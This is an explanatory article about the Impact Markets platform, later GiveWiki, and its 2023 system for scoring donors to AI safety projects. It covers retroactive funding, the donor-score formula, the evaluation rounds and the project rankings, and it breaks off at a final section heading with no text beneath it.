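# Impact Markets' 2023 AI safety contest: donor scores and retroactive evaluation

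## What was Impact Markets, and what kind of contest did it run in 2023?

Impact Markets was an online platform that Dawn Drescher and a small team launched in May 2022 to reward charitable projects according to how well they turned out. Its users came mostly from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to direct money and work to where they do the most good. In 2023 the platform turned to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Projects in that field posted appeals for money, donors recorded their donations, and evaluators later judged the work. In the contest, donors competed for places in a ranking that favored those who had backed good projects early. Any prizes were to come from outside funders and go to the donors at the top.

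### Paying for results

Impact Markets was based on retroactive funding, which means paying for work after it is done, according to how well it turned out. Governments and large foundations already do something similar through social impact bonds, in which investors fund a programme and the government or foundation pays them back if the programme reaches agreed targets. Drescher's team wanted to make the same arrangement available to small charitable projects of every kind.

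Scott Alexander gives an example in *Impact Markets: The Annoying Details*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A founder has a plan to end malaria in Senegal that will cost $1 million and, if it works, be worth $5 million to the people of Senegal, but ordinary foundations don't believe in it. The founder divides the credit for the project into shares and sells them all to investors for $1 million, which pays for the work. The plan succeeds, and a foundation buys the shares for $5 million, giving the investors a $4 million profit. Had the plan failed, the investors would have lost their $1 million and the foundation would have paid nothing.

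An impact certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a defined piece of charitable work. In an impact market, people trade these certificates, and early backers take the risk. A retroactive funder, the person or foundation that pays for results at the end, then rewards them for the successes.

Alexander uses an example to explain why a foundation would pay more for a finished project than the project cost. Suppose one malaria project in four succeeds and each costs $1 million. A foundation that picks blindly must spend $4 million for every success, while an investor who knows the field well enough to be right half the time spends only $2 million. Any price between $2 million and $4 million for the successful project's certificate leaves both better off. The gain comes entirely from the investor's better judgment, so it shrinks as projects become safer bets. If nine projects in ten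 succeeded, blind picking would cost about $1.1 million per success, and even a perfect investor could save the foundation only a tenth of that. Drescher therefore expected impact markets to suit young, speculative projects and to be of little use to charities with a strong track record.

What the buyer of a certificate owns is hard to define. Alexander pointed out that a scientist who cures malaria cannot sell the reputation that comes with it, and a billionaire who buys the credit for a village water pump will annoy the people who built it. Drescher and Brooks, in *Experiment in Retroactive Funding* (2022), avoided most of these problems by defining a certificate narrowly, as "an entitlement to a fraction of future retroactive funding for that action". The buyer owns a claim on later rewards, while credit for the work stays with the people who did it.

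The team also used "impact" in a particular sense. Replying to a reader's question under *The Retroactive Funding Landscape* (Drescher, 2023), Drescher used the example of a forest conservation project to distinguish impact from outputs and outcomes. The project's output is a stretch of woodland that nobody logs. One outcome is the carbon dioxide that the trees absorb, and another may be that loggers cut down a different wood instead. Impact is the net value of all such effects, so it is much harder to judge than the fixed targets of a social impact bond.

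### The 2022 contest for forum posts

The team first tried the idea on a small scale, with posts on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Drescher and Brooks announced that they and other interested funders wanted to spend about $10,000 on shares in the credit for posts from May and June 2022. Including May let authors enter posts they had already written, and June gave them time to write new ones. Authors registered a certificate for each post. The team set aside July for judging and would then make offers, which authors could refuse or negotiate.

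The contest left out one part of the model because, for legal reasons, nobody could invest in a post before it existed. The rules warned entrants that taking advance money or promising future profits might break securities law. Alexander, describing the contest while it was under way, thought this left something equivalent to ordinary prizes for good posts. He wrote that at best it would encourage a few people to do cheap things they might have done anyway.

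Dawn Drescher described the judging afterwards in *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*. The judges had planned to use the Utility Function Extractor, a tool that builds a scale from users' estimates of how many times more valuable one item is than another. But Drescher already had a rough number in mind for each post and was calculating the ratios from those, so the judges entered their numbers directly into a spreadsheet, then normalised and averaged them. To convert the results to dollars, they estimated how much money and time it would have taken to find someone and commission a post of the same quality, using the early budgets and output of the research organisation Rethink Priorities as a guide. At those valuations, the budget could buy only 20% of each certificate, so the team offered each chosen author money for that share of the credit. An author whose post it valued at $2,000 would get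 $400.

The team chose nine posts, on subjects from newborn deaths to the way machine-learning researchers talk about advanced AI. Most authors accepted the team's offers, which surprised Drescher, because authors in earlier trials had put too high a long-run value on their work to sell at such prices. One author negotiated a higher offer.

The team was disappointed that the contest produced so little new writing. They had expected about 40% of the entries to be new, but only 3 of the 20 valid entries (15%) were. Drescher was fairly sure that the contest had prompted those three. The other 17 entries were already finished work, submitted to compete for payment.

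Drescher concluded from this that early investment is crucial. A founder who can manage without help has no reason to sell shares cheaply at the start, so a cheap early sale is evidence that the project would not have happened without the money. A prize at the end provides no such evidence. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the contest is weak support for it, because there were only twenty entries and the rules had invited old posts. The organisers also conceded, in a comment under the announcement, that an uncertain reward of a few hundred dollars has a very small expected value. A larger prize, or a rule against old posts, might have raised the share of new writing without any investors.

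### Why the certificates went

By the time the platform turned to AI safety, it had stopped issuing certificates and was keeping the old ones on its site only as an archive. Drescher (2023) explained why in *A Fresh FAQ on GiveWiki and Impact Markets Generally*.

Founders were reluctant to issue certificates. To issue one, they had to describe their plans and contributors in some detail and promise never to sell overlapping claims, and few would do this without a fairly strong prospect of being paid. US law was a second obstacle. Only accredited investors, broadly people above a set level of wealth or income, could trade certificates, and a platform that helped them find one another risked falling under the rules for broker-dealers, the licensed middlemen of the securities trade. Drescher estimated that resolving this would cost more than $100,000 in legal fees, with a real chance of failure,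 and would serve only a handful of rich users in one country.

The second problem was a lack of buyers. After months of outreach and several conference talks, the team had interested two retroactive funders, one of them Alexander. Both soon lost most of their money because it depended on the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The fund's regranting programme had also recommended an investment in Impact Markets. The lack of buyers made the first problem worse, since only the prospect of a buyer might have persuaded founders to do the paperwork.

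Drescher also expected that shares in the platform's projects would seldom be traded because the projects were so small. Most would need between $10,000 and $100,000 to start, and even the most successful would rarely be worth more than a few million. The platform never grew large enough to face this problem.

Certificates were still possible. In March 2023 Alexander ran a trial of them with Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, and the two promised at least $20,000 in retroactive grants for forecasting projects. That October, ACX (2023) reported that investors had funded 18 projects. Drescher had judged only that the cost and legal risk were too high for Impact Markets at the size it had reached.

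### A contest among donors

A donor score replaced the certificate. *Play Regrantor* (Drescher and Colbourn, 2023), published on 17 May 2023, invited donors to compete. A regrantor is someone who gives away a budget provided by a funder. On this platform, donors would earn that role through their record rather than by appointment. Donors who thought a charity was excellent and short of money were to persuade it to register and then enter their donation, which the charity had to confirm. Once the project had results to show, it could request a review. A good review raised its donors' scores, and those who had given early gained most.

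Donors could win money only through prizes for reaching the top of the ranking, and no philanthropic funders had yet come forward to provide them. A funder might offer cash, or a budget for the winner to give to other projects. Drescher hoped that a substantial number of people would eventually be able to make a living from the prizes they won by making small, well-chosen donations, but said that in early 2023 the platform was "not there yet".

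Donors now took the place of the investors. This kept part of the lesson of 2022, because early money again counted for more than late money. Part of it was lost, because selling shares cheaply is informative only since the founder gives something up, and a founder gives up nothing by accepting a donation. An early gift therefore shows that the donor believed in the project, but not whether the project would have gone ahead anyway.

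Linda Linsefors, commenting under the announcement, asked whether Impact Markets was still an impact market, since it looked to her like a fundraising platform. Drescher partly agreed, suggesting that it was perhaps an "impact aggregator" for now, much as the forecasting site Metaculus prefers to call itself a "prediction aggregator".

On its overview page, *Impact Markets*, the team described impact markets as "series of nested prize contests", in which founders compete for investors' money and investors compete for the retroactive funder's. This is a looser use of "contest" than a call for entries with judges and a cash prize. The only contest announcement among the posts listed on that page is from 2022, and no announcement, rules page or winners' list has come to light for a separate cash-prize contest in 2023. The closest thing to a list of results is *The Top AI Safety Bets for 2023*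 (Drescher, 2023), which ranks projects as a guide for donors but awards no prizes.

A different 2023 contest, easily confused with this one, combined AI safety, cash prizes and certificates. On 10 March, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 across six winning essays (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Entrants wrote about when human-level AI might arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. According to Manifund's *AI Worldviews* page, entrants could sell a share of their possible winnings to accredited investors through Manifund, another platform for funding charitable projects.

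### Names and phases

The platform changed its name twice in 2023. On 8 May, when it was still called Impact Markets, *One form to help us build a crowdsourced charity evaluator* (Drescher, 2023) described it as "cause-neutral", meaning open to charity of any kind. By 29 September it was called AI Safety Impact Markets. Some weeks later, *Regrant up to $600,000 to AI safety projects with GiveWiki* introduced the name AI Safety GiveWiki, as a better description of a shared guide to giving and a play on *wikiwiki*, "quick". The new name was in use by 11 November, and *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* shortened it to "the GiveWiki". GoodX was the company behind the platform under all three names. It was a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The label "AI safety contest" therefore fits only the later part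 of the year, and even in November projects in other fields could still join.

The renaming also makes the FAQ harder to date. It is dated 6 April 2023 but describes the AI Safety GiveWiki, so the team must have revised it in the autumn or later. The URL of the copy on the forum LessWrong still contains the older title, *A Fresh FAQ on Impact Markets*. The long-term plan in the FAQ is older than the revision, because Drescher gave Linsefors the same plan, almost word for word, on 23 May.

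That plan had three phases. In the first, the platform would work with donor scores alone, and funders could attach prizes to them. Drescher chose scores because they were legally safe, since anyone in the world could take part without being an accredited investor. Scores were also meant to give donors who judged projects correctly more influence over the platform's recommendations. This imitated a strength of financial markets, where investors who judge companies correctly make money and can use it to invest more, which increases their influence over prices.

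The second phase, which would begin at around 100 monthly active users, would introduce a play currency called "impact credits". High-scoring donors would receive credits and could pass them on within the platform, taking over some of the evaluators' work. Influence over the rewards would gradually shift from the people with prize money to the donors with the best records.

In the third phase, people could trade the credits for dollars, as companies already trade carbon credits. Governments and foundations would post standing offers to buy, and profit-seeking investors would back young charities in the hope of earning credits to sell. This would bring back the investors whom the law had kept out in 2022. It would also avoid the problem of tiny markets, because credits from every project would be interchangeable and could trade in one place. Drescher called this a long-term vision, and it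 depended on legal work that the team had not yet raised the money to do.

The platform was still in the first phase when Drescher described it at conferences in Berlin and Warsaw that year. The edited talk, *AI Safety Impact Markets (now GiveWiki)*, says that the platform had 46 projects and that the team was still looking for more donors to make the first gifts to them.

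## How did projects enter, and how did donors earn credit?

A founder could post a project on the platform in about five minutes. According to Drescher's FAQ, this required only a title and a link to a page that accepted donations, such as PayPal. The description could take any form, so founders could reuse an old grant application. Drescher hoped this would spare them from rewriting the same proposal for every foundation. Donors gave money directly to projects, and the platform only recorded the donations.

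In a comment under *AI Safety Impact Markets*, Drescher said that the likely reward was barely enough to persuade some founders to spend five minutes posting a project, and that she had posted some projects herself before handing the pages over to the founders. At that point, donors had expressed interest in giving $391,000 through the platform. If a tenth of that was donated and about 50 projects shared it, the average project would get less than $1,000.

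The payment link also determined whether visitors saw a project by default. Drescher explained in a reply on LessWrong that filling in that field switched a project from "Not currently accepting donations" to "Accepting donations", and that the site showed only projects accepting donations by default. The team itself had created a page for Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, but could not find a donation link, so the page did not appear in the default list.

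The team reviewed every project and removed any that looked harmful. Because all pages were public, the team also asked founders to leave out classified information and information hazards, meaning facts that could help someone do damage. Donors could ask the researcher questions on the project's page, where everyone could read the answers. The team asked founders to publish their projects' fundraising goals.

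After giving to the book, a donor registered the date and amount of the gift on the site. At first the project had to confirm each entry, but by the autumn the platform only notified the project, which could veto false entries.

A donor with $1,000 may hesitate to back a project that needs at least $10,000 to be useful. Kickstarter handles this by collecting the money only if enough people pledge. The team could not easily do the same, but Drescher offered to add a pledge system, if users wanted one, that would alert donors once their combined pledges reached the target.

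Each project had an end date, which the founder could postpone. Once the date had passed and the book was finished, the researcher could ask for an evaluation.

### Judging the finished work

Evaluators examined a project's artifacts, the things it left behind. Books, papers and videos were the easiest to judge because evaluators could read or watch them. A conference leaves only traces, such as recordings and attendance figures. Whole organisations were the hardest to judge because they have no end date, do much of their work in private, and may not have produced their best results yet. Drescher therefore warned them to expect low scores. An organisation could avoid part of the problem by posting each of its outputs as a separate project.

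According to the FAQ, evaluators of a book, for example, mainly had to check that it existed and that someone had put effort into it. Their ethical views would affect the scores, and Drescher hoped to find several evaluators so that disagreements would average out. To score the book, an evaluator was to imagine that it did not exist and ask, "How much would I have to pay?" to make it happen. If the book was harmful, the evaluator was to imagine a fairy who could undo it and ask how much they would pay for that.

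Asking what an evaluator would have to pay for a book measures its cost of production, much like the commissioning cost the judges estimated in 2022, while asking what an evaluator would pay to be rid of a book measures the harm it does. A short paper that redirects a whole field might cost little to commission but be worth a great deal, and the guideline did not specify which figure should count.

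The instructions for the autumn evaluation round, which Drescher quoted in a comment, settled the question in favor of value. Each evaluator received an imaginary budget of 1,000 credits to divide among the projects in proportion to their impact. Evaluators were told to ignore what the work had cost and how hard it had been to produce, but to consider whether someone else would have produced something equivalent anyway. They were also told to judge projects by their ex ante value, meaning how good they had looked in expectation before they began, so that a bad project could not score well through luck. The team then averaged the credits in a way that limited the effect of evaluators recusing themselves from particular projects. The question about the fairy had allowed for scores below zero, but a budget of credits has no obvious way to include them.

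### The donor score

To compute the score, the platform first worked out each donor's contribution to a project as a fraction, which was larger for earlier and bigger gifts. It multiplied that fraction by the project's evaluation, then added up the results for every project the donor had supported:

donor score = sum over all projects of (donor's share of the contribution × project's evaluation)

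Earliness here means a donor's place in the order of donations, regardless of how much time passes between them. Drescher wanted funding systems to reward early donations because donors tend to wait in the hope that somebody else will pay, which leaves charities unsure whether they will reach their goals. The size of a gift also counted because the team took it as a sign of the donor's confidence.

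Impact Markets illustrated the rule with two imaginary projects, Antiviral Algae and Rainwater Refinement, each with three donors. Alex gave to Antiviral Algae on the first day, Avery on the second, and Ash, who gave the most, on the third. Ryan gave early to Rainwater Refinement, River gave a lot, and Rowan came in between. The evaluators then awarded Antiviral Algae 200 points and Rainwater Refinement 100.

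The team didn't publish the sizes of these gifts or the exact weights, so the amounts and shares in this table are illustrative. The shares are calculated as if each dollar of the second gift earned half as much credit as a dollar of the first, and each dollar of the third gift earned one-third as much.

| Donor | Project and evaluation | Place | Gift | Weighted gift | Share | Donor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
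| Alex | Antiviral Algae (200) | 1st | $700 | 700 | 35% | 70 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae (200) | 2nd | $600 | 300 | 15% | 30 |
| Ash | Antiviral Algae (200) | 3rd | $3,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 100 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement (100) | 1st | $700 | 700 | 35% | 35 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement (100) | 2nd | $600 | 300 | 15% | 15 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement (100) | 3rd | $3,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50 |

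Ash comes first and Alex second, as in the team's own ranking. Alex gave less than a quarter as much as River but ranks higher because Alex gave first, and to the project that turned out twice as well. The result depends on the weights. If the pattern of giving is the same in both projects, Ash and Alex take the top two places only when the large late gift earns more credit than the small early one, but less than twice as much. If it earns more than twice as much, River overtakes Alex.

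The formula adds up successes without subtracting failures. A donor who backs twenty projects, two of which succeed, gets the same score as a donor who makes the same gifts to only those two. The first donor's only penalty is the money given to the other eighteen.

Drescher defended the instruction to ignore costs on similar grounds. Donors to an overpriced project already lose out because they could have spent the money better elsewhere, so marking the project down as well would count the same fault twice. Under the formula, if a project needs ten times as much money to achieve the same result, each dollar buys roughly a tenth of the share and therefore earns a tenth of the score. But this works only if the platform knows about most of the project's donations, which it often did not.

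In May 2023, a score above 200 was enough to put a donor in the top ten. A funder who disagreed with the evaluators could score the projects personally, and the team would compute a separate donor ranking from those scores. A reader commenting on *AI Safety Impact Markets* suggested giving donors several scores for different goals, such as preventing human extinction and preventing extreme suffering, arguing that some philosophical disputes could change the value of a piece of work by many orders of magnitude.

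### From donors back to projects

The platform then used the donors' records to rank projects, including those no evaluator had seen. A project's support score depended on how large and how early its donations were, and on the scores of the donors who made them. Drescher summarised the sequence as "Project credits → donor scores → project support". For example, a good evaluation of Antiviral Algae would raise the donor scores of Ash and Alex, which would raise the support score of every other project they had backed.

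For the researcher with the book, the best strategy was therefore to persuade friends to donate and register their gifts, then use that early support to approach a highly ranked donor. But Drescher advised an animal rights project to approach an animal rights specialist who ranked eighth rather than an AI specialist who ranked first, because other animal rights donors would be more likely to follow someone who specialized in their field.

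Drescher compared the process to price discovery, in which trading gradually moves a price to reflect what traders know. Donors with good records played the role of successful investors, and people without time for research could follow them. The comparison is fair for good news but weaker for bad news. An investor who thinks a company is overrated can sell its shares and push the price down. A donor who thought a project was overrated could withhold money or ask an awkward question on its page, but neither would lower the project's support score.

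A donor's influence depended on rank rather than on the score itself. In comments on LessWrong about the December 2023 recommendations, Drescher explained that each step up the donor ranking added one unit of influence. If the six donors in the table made up the whole ranking, Ash would count for 6 and River for 4, although Ash's score is twice River's. Drescher chose this method because she assumed that wealth was much more unequally distributed than expertise. Her concern about wealth was reasonable, since the top three places in the complete ranking belonged to the investor Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and FTX's defunct Future Fund.

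Another safeguard worked against the platform's purpose. If one donor accounted for more than 90% of the influence on a project's score, the platform ignored that donor, on the grounds that it had too little data to score the project. A scout who discovers an unknown project is at first its only donor, so the scout's gift did nothing for the project's ranking until other donors' registered gifts supplied at least 10% of the influence. Drescher acknowledged that this was more likely to happen to top donors. She had promised founders in her FAQ that a donation from a top donor would lift their project far up the list, but under this rule it would do so only if others had given too.

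### Luck, old gifts and missing data

One lucky gift could distort the donor ranking for years. Drescher gave the example of a substantial first donation to Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds, a line of research she admired on how agents in distant parts of the universe might cooperate. The donor would receive a very high score for being right once, and might stay at the top until others caught up. If that donor held a 90% share in a project worth 1,000 points, a careful donor who usually earned a 30% share in projects worth 100 points would need thirty successes to match that score.

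The team was trying out two variants of the score to address this. One ignored the size of gifts and counted only their order. Every project has a first donor, so a single first gift would stand out less. But $10 would then earn as much as $10,000, and a donor could collect first places by giving a token sum to every new project. The other variant counted only donations from the past year, so no one could keep a high score because of an old success. This suits research badly, because a donor who backed an eighteen-month project at the start would lose the credit before the evaluators saw the result. Using ranks in the support score avoids both drawbacks and limits how much a lucky donor can sway the recommendations. It doesn't change the donor ranking, however, and any prizes would depend on that ranking.

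In May, Drescher and Colbourn let donors import their whole giving history, but said they would eventually limit imports to the past month. In December the team was still offering to import old donations in bulk. A prize for an old gift cannot have prompted the gift, and the 2022 payments for old forum posts had the same fault. But an old gift is as good as a new one as evidence of a donor's judgment, and without imports the platform would have started with almost no records.

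Few donors supplied such records. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* used data on 220 donors, only 36 of whom had entered their donations or sent them in. Most of the data came from public sources, which overrepresent grants by professional funds and gifts to well-known organizations. Drescher conceded that the top three recommendations mostly showed which projects were popular with grantmakers in effective altruism, and that a low score might well be undeserved. This was a serious limitation for a platform meant to find small projects that large funders had missed.

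The gaps in the data also made it hard to tell which projects still needed money. Ideally, a donor would earn less credit for giving to a project that already had enough. Drescher experimented with a funding goal of about $100,000 per project, beyond which the credit for further gifts fell ten times as steeply, but this changed the results too little to justify the extra complexity. The rule could also have unfairly rewarded projects for keeping poor records, since a project would look short of money if its donors had not registered their gifts. Drescher planned to require projects, from 2024, to state their fundraising goals and update them regularly. Until then, she asked donors to check that a project was still raising money.

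## Who judged the projects, and what came of it?

Evaluators judged the platform's projects in three rounds, but Drescher published a full account only of the third, which finished in November 2023. Drescher said only that three people judged the first two rounds and could settle matters in a call. At least one of those rounds took place before mid-May, since donors already had scores by then, and scores depended on evaluations.

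### The third round

The team recruited ten evaluators for the third round: Steven Kaas, Dima Krasheninnikov, Linda Linsefors, Mikhail Samin, Charbel-Raphael Segerie, Konrad Seifert, Imma Six, Magdalena Wache and two people listed under single names, Gurkenglas and Plex. Linsefors was the reader who had asked in May whether Impact Markets was still a market. Drescher and two colleagues, Matt Brooks and Frankie Parise, "may also have pitched in". Some of these people turned out to have no time for judging, but Drescher named them all because some of the discussion had taken place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The longer list made it harder to guess who had written which comment, but it left readers unable to tell how many people had judged any given project.

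The team chose projects that had already signed up to the platform, in some cases with Drescher's help. It considered only those that were accepting donations and had annual budgets roughly estimated in the five or low six figures. Evaluators mostly looked at work from 2023 to assess what each project was currently doing. The Center for Reducing Suffering, for example, got credit for a new audiobook but not for the book itself, which had come out in 2022. The team made exceptions for projects with too little recent work, so evaluators judged AI Safety Events, which had paused in early 2023, on events from 2022.

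A larger group could not settle everything in a call, so the team needed methods that evaluators could apply on their own. It used two, in case one failed. Evaluators scored individual outputs, such as papers and videos, for quality and impact, and divided a budget of credits among whole projects.

### Why scoring single outputs failed

Scores from different people are hard to compare because one evaluator's 20 may be another's 2. Drescher therefore picked a reference output, a video from the series The Inside View called "AI Takeover Does Not Mean What You Think It Means". She could use each evaluator's score for the video to see how that person was using the scale, and adjust their other scores to match.

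The method needed more evaluators than the team had. After eight weeks, only ten outputs had more than one evaluation, and only two had more than two. AI Safety Support and AI Safety Events finished far ahead of every other project, but their scores came from only one or two people. Drescher attributed most of their lead to the optimizer's curse, which means that the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high. Having more evaluators reduces this effect because their errors partly cancel out.

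A single evaluator's judgment could greatly widen the range of scores. AI Safety Events had run a social gathering at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference. One evaluator used an existing model of the value of such events to estimate that the gathering had about 300 times the impact of the reference video. The estimate for an AI safety "unconference" at the same conference was even higher.

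Drescher dropped the output scores and relied on the credits, because each evaluator had only 1,000 to give and so a single enthusiast could sway the result less. For example, one evaluator might think a project is 300 times as valuable as each of 20 others, while a second thinks all 21 are equal. If the first evaluator scores the project 300 and the others 1, and the second scores every project 1, the project's average score is about 150 times that of the others. With credits, the first evaluator gives the project about 938 and the second gives it about 48. Its average is then 493, about 19 times the others' average of 25. If the enthusiast was right, the credits understate the project's value. Drescher planned to use only credits in the next round.

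### The ranking by credits

The table lists all 21 projects with their credits. The last column shows the support score for projects that scored above 200. The platform used this score to decide its recommendations.

| Rank | Credits | Project | Support score, if above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1768 | FAR AI | 213 |
| 2 | 1457 | AI Safety Events | – |
| 3 | 842 | Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR) | over 200 |
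| 4 | 695 | AI Safety Support | 212 |
| 5 | 607 | Center for the Study of Existential Risk | – |
| 6 | 601 | Rational Animations | 212 |
| 7 | 579 | Campaign for AI Safety | – |
| 8 | 566 | AI X-risk Research Podcast | – |
| 9 | 490 | Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 213 |
| 10 | 481 | Pour Demain | over 200 |
| 11 | 476 | Alignment Jam | over 200 |
| 12 | 466 | The Inside View | – |
| 13 | 415 | EffiSciences | – |
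| 14 | 397 | Center for Reducing Suffering | over 200 |
| 15 | 233 | Modeling Cooperation | – |
| 16 | 158 | QACI | – |
| 17 | 151 | AI Objectives Institute | – |
| 18 | 142 | Virtual AI Safety Unconference | – |
| 19 | 131 | Alignment Plans | – |
| 20 | 105 | AI Safety Ideas | – |
| 21 | 96 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | over 200 |

FAR AI, which develops research programmes too expensive for universities and not yet ready for companies, received 18 times as many credits as the last-place project. FAR AI and AI Safety Events together received 30% of all credits.

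The comments Drescher published explain little of this ranking. FAR AI came first despite doubts about two of its papers. One evaluator liked the paper on training language models with human preferences, but suspected that it added little to what OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would have published anyway. The other paper, on code generation, prompted the worry that it had made AI systems more capable and so done harm.

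The comments on CEEALAR, better known as the EA Hotel, fit its rank more closely. One evaluator thought it had no "particularly impressive direct outputs" but that its indirect ones, which are hard to measure, were "really good". QACI, a proposal by the research group Orthogonal for giving an AI a formally defined goal, got 158 credits. The comment on it described it as very unlikely to work but highly impactful if it did. Evaluators were supposed to judge how good a project had looked in expectation, so a long shot could in principle earn a high score.

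A reader on the EA Forum, calebp, was confused about what the ranking meant and asked whether the comments captured the main reasons for each project's score. Drescher did not answer directly, but advised against focusing too much on the credits, which were meant to give donors a track record. She said the chain of scores had to "bottom out somewhere", and that it ended in the evaluators' judgment. When calebp asked whether the process implied that FAR AI and AI Safety Events had a similar impact over the past year, she said yes, except that the events dated from 2022.

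Even on that reading, two projects with similar credits are not necessarily equally good places for the next donation. The team did not factor cost into the credits, partly because, Drescher explained, it had no cost data. She considered asking for costs or estimating them in a later round.

### How ninth place tied for first

The Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that promotes international cooperation against global catastrophes, came ninth in credits with 490. In the final recommendations it tied for first place with FAR AI, each with a support score of 213. AI Safety Events, which came second in credits with 1,457, was not recommended.

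A project's credits went to its donors' records, and its support score depended on who its donors were. Grants from professional funds had raised the Simon Institute's score. AI Safety Events had too few registered donations for the platform to calculate much, and Drescher asked its past supporters to register their donations.

The same mechanism raised the scores of projects that the round had not covered. Eighteen projects on the November list had support scores above 200, and nine of them do not appear in the credit table, including the Alignment Research Center and the research organisation Ought, which both scored 212. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute was last in credits but also scored above 200. Lightcone scored 208, according to a reader's comment on Drescher's post.

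Drescher called score differences of a point or so "probably quite uninformative", since new data or a small change to the algorithm could reverse the order. By December, she reported in *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season*, 22 projects had scores between 186 and 213. She found the narrow range plausible because AI safety is so uncertain that large gaps would have made her suspicious. When a reader pointed out a steep drop after the 22nd project, Drescher traced it to the rule that ignored any donor with more than 90% of the influence on a project. Many projects below the drop had a gift from one highly ranked donor and hardly any other registered support.

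For donors who wanted less conventional options, Drescher suggested Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Each scored 209, with little or no influence from professional grantmakers. For the Center on Long-Term Risk, Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the influence on the score and Jaan Tallinn for 10%, while seven other donors shared the rest. This mix of donors was closer to the broad pool of independent judgments that Impact Markets had hoped to collect.

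### Ties between judges and projects

Drescher later said that concentrating on AI safety had let the team recruit evaluators from its own networks. This made it easier to find people who knew the field, but it also made them more likely to know or depend on the projects they were judging. The comments confirm some of these ties. One evaluator of the unconference had attended it. Another had repeatedly learned of opportunities through AI Safety Support's online chat group, one of the outputs under review. Someone who commented in favor of CEEALAR found it "kind of stress-reducing" to know that the hotel offered a place to live if they couldn't find a job.

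Familiarity of this kind is also evidence, since someone who has attended an event knows more about it than someone who has only read the attendance figures. But an evaluator who founded a project or works for it has a conflict of interest. Drescher's write-up names the evaluators without giving their affiliations, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them had such a conflict. The instructions allowed recusals, but she published no rule on when evaluators had to recuse themselves and no list of those who did. Nothing in the published record shows that anyone scored their own project, but readers could not rule it out. Since the names were already public, adding affiliations would have reduced the evaluators' anonymity very little.

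The platform's most prominent donor, Greg Colbourn, also had a link to a judged project. Colbourn, who wrote the May announcement with Drescher, was the founder and executive director of CEEALAR, which came third in credits. *Apply to CEEALAR to do AGI moratorium work* invited people to stay there while campaigning for a halt to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. In *Greg Colbourn's Shortform*, he later announced plans to hand over management of the organisation and remain a trustee, to spend more time on slowing AI down. He is not on the list of evaluators.

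### Pledges and payments

The headline of the May announcement invited donors to "move up to $250,000". Colbourn had firmly committed $50,000 of this to projects working towards an AGI moratorium. The other $200,000 was what Drescher and Colbourn called "non-binding expressions of interest". The team had asked donors whether they would consider using the platform and how much they planned to give away that year, then added up the answers, so this figure included money donors might well spend on projects the platform had never listed.

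In September the total was about $391,000, from 38 donors, and Drescher hoped to raise it to $1 million or more to attract project scouts. By the second name change it had reached $614,000, from about 50 donors, and by November it was above $700,000.

Drescher guessed that about a tenth of the $391,000 would arrive, which would average $782 for each of the 50 or so projects then on the platform. She thought the top projects might hope for $10,000 or more and the bottom ones could probably expect nothing. The total later grew, but the average did not rise because the number of projects grew too. In November, 106 projects were visible and raising money, and a tenth of $700,000 would have given each of them $660.

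In a comment under the May announcement, Dawn Drescher said that any prizes would "basically take the shape of follow-on donations". There is no record that any funder offered a prize in 2023, or that the platform paid one. Money did change hands in the 2022 forum contest, where the team and Austin Chen of Manifold Markets split the purchased shares equally, according to Drescher's account. The team also intended to pay the 2023 evaluators, but Drescher did not report in the write-up whether it did.

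The amount donors gave because of the platform is harder to establish, and no total has been found. The donation form had a field for the source of the recommendation, and in December Drescher asked donors to fill it in so that the team could track the platform's influence.

Colbourn's giving is the best-documented case, but no published record connects a particular gift to the platform. In *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI*, Colbourn reported having donated more than $150,000 to people and projects in that field since the spring of 2023, three times the May commitment. Most of it was seed money for individuals and for efforts too new to be organisations, the kind of early gift the platform was meant to encourage. Drescher wrote that one of the platform's biggest donors was using it to find projects pushing for a pause in AI development, but Colbourn's post does not mention the platform.

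The same post suggests that the platform had not solved Colbourn's coordination problem. Colbourn felt "quite isolated" as a donor in the field and proposed a circle of four to six people who would each commit about $100,000 over 2024 and discuss opportunities in a monthly call. Such a group would not need a donor ranking or an evaluation round, because its members could ask one another why they like a project.

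### Why few donors used it

The platform attracted projects more easily than people willing to guide or follow its recommendations. As of autumn 2023, only 14 users had said they wanted to inform the rankings. In a 2024 comment, Drescher wrote that it had been very hard to find donors or grantmakers who wanted to use the system, and gave three reasons. Most of the grantmakers the team knew had lost their funding when FTX collapsed in November 2022, others wanted to wait until the system was mature, and many smaller donors had no trouble finding good projects that needed money.

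The loss of funding was bad luck and could reverse. Donors' wish to wait is a common problem for platforms whose value depends on their users, since the rankings could not mature until more donors supplied data. It is more damaging that small donors found projects easily, because the platform was built on the assumption that they needed help. This also makes the $700,000 weaker evidence of demand, since the form took only a minute to fill in and many donors who did so could evidently manage without the recommendations.

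Manifund, which had much better access to funders, also struggled to make impact markets work at a small scale. According to *What happened to impact markets*, a retrospective by one of its founders, small trials were not worth the complication because few people have the judgment of a good early investor and coordinating everyone is expensive. By then, Manifund had moved most of its effort to regranting and a general platform for grant applications.

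Drescher said in 2024 that GiveWiki would stay online but would probably have to wait until grantmakers again had more money than they could easily place. There is no sign of a fourth evaluation round or of a formal announcement that the platform had closed.

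## Are impact certificates and retroactive rewards a good way to fund AI safety work?

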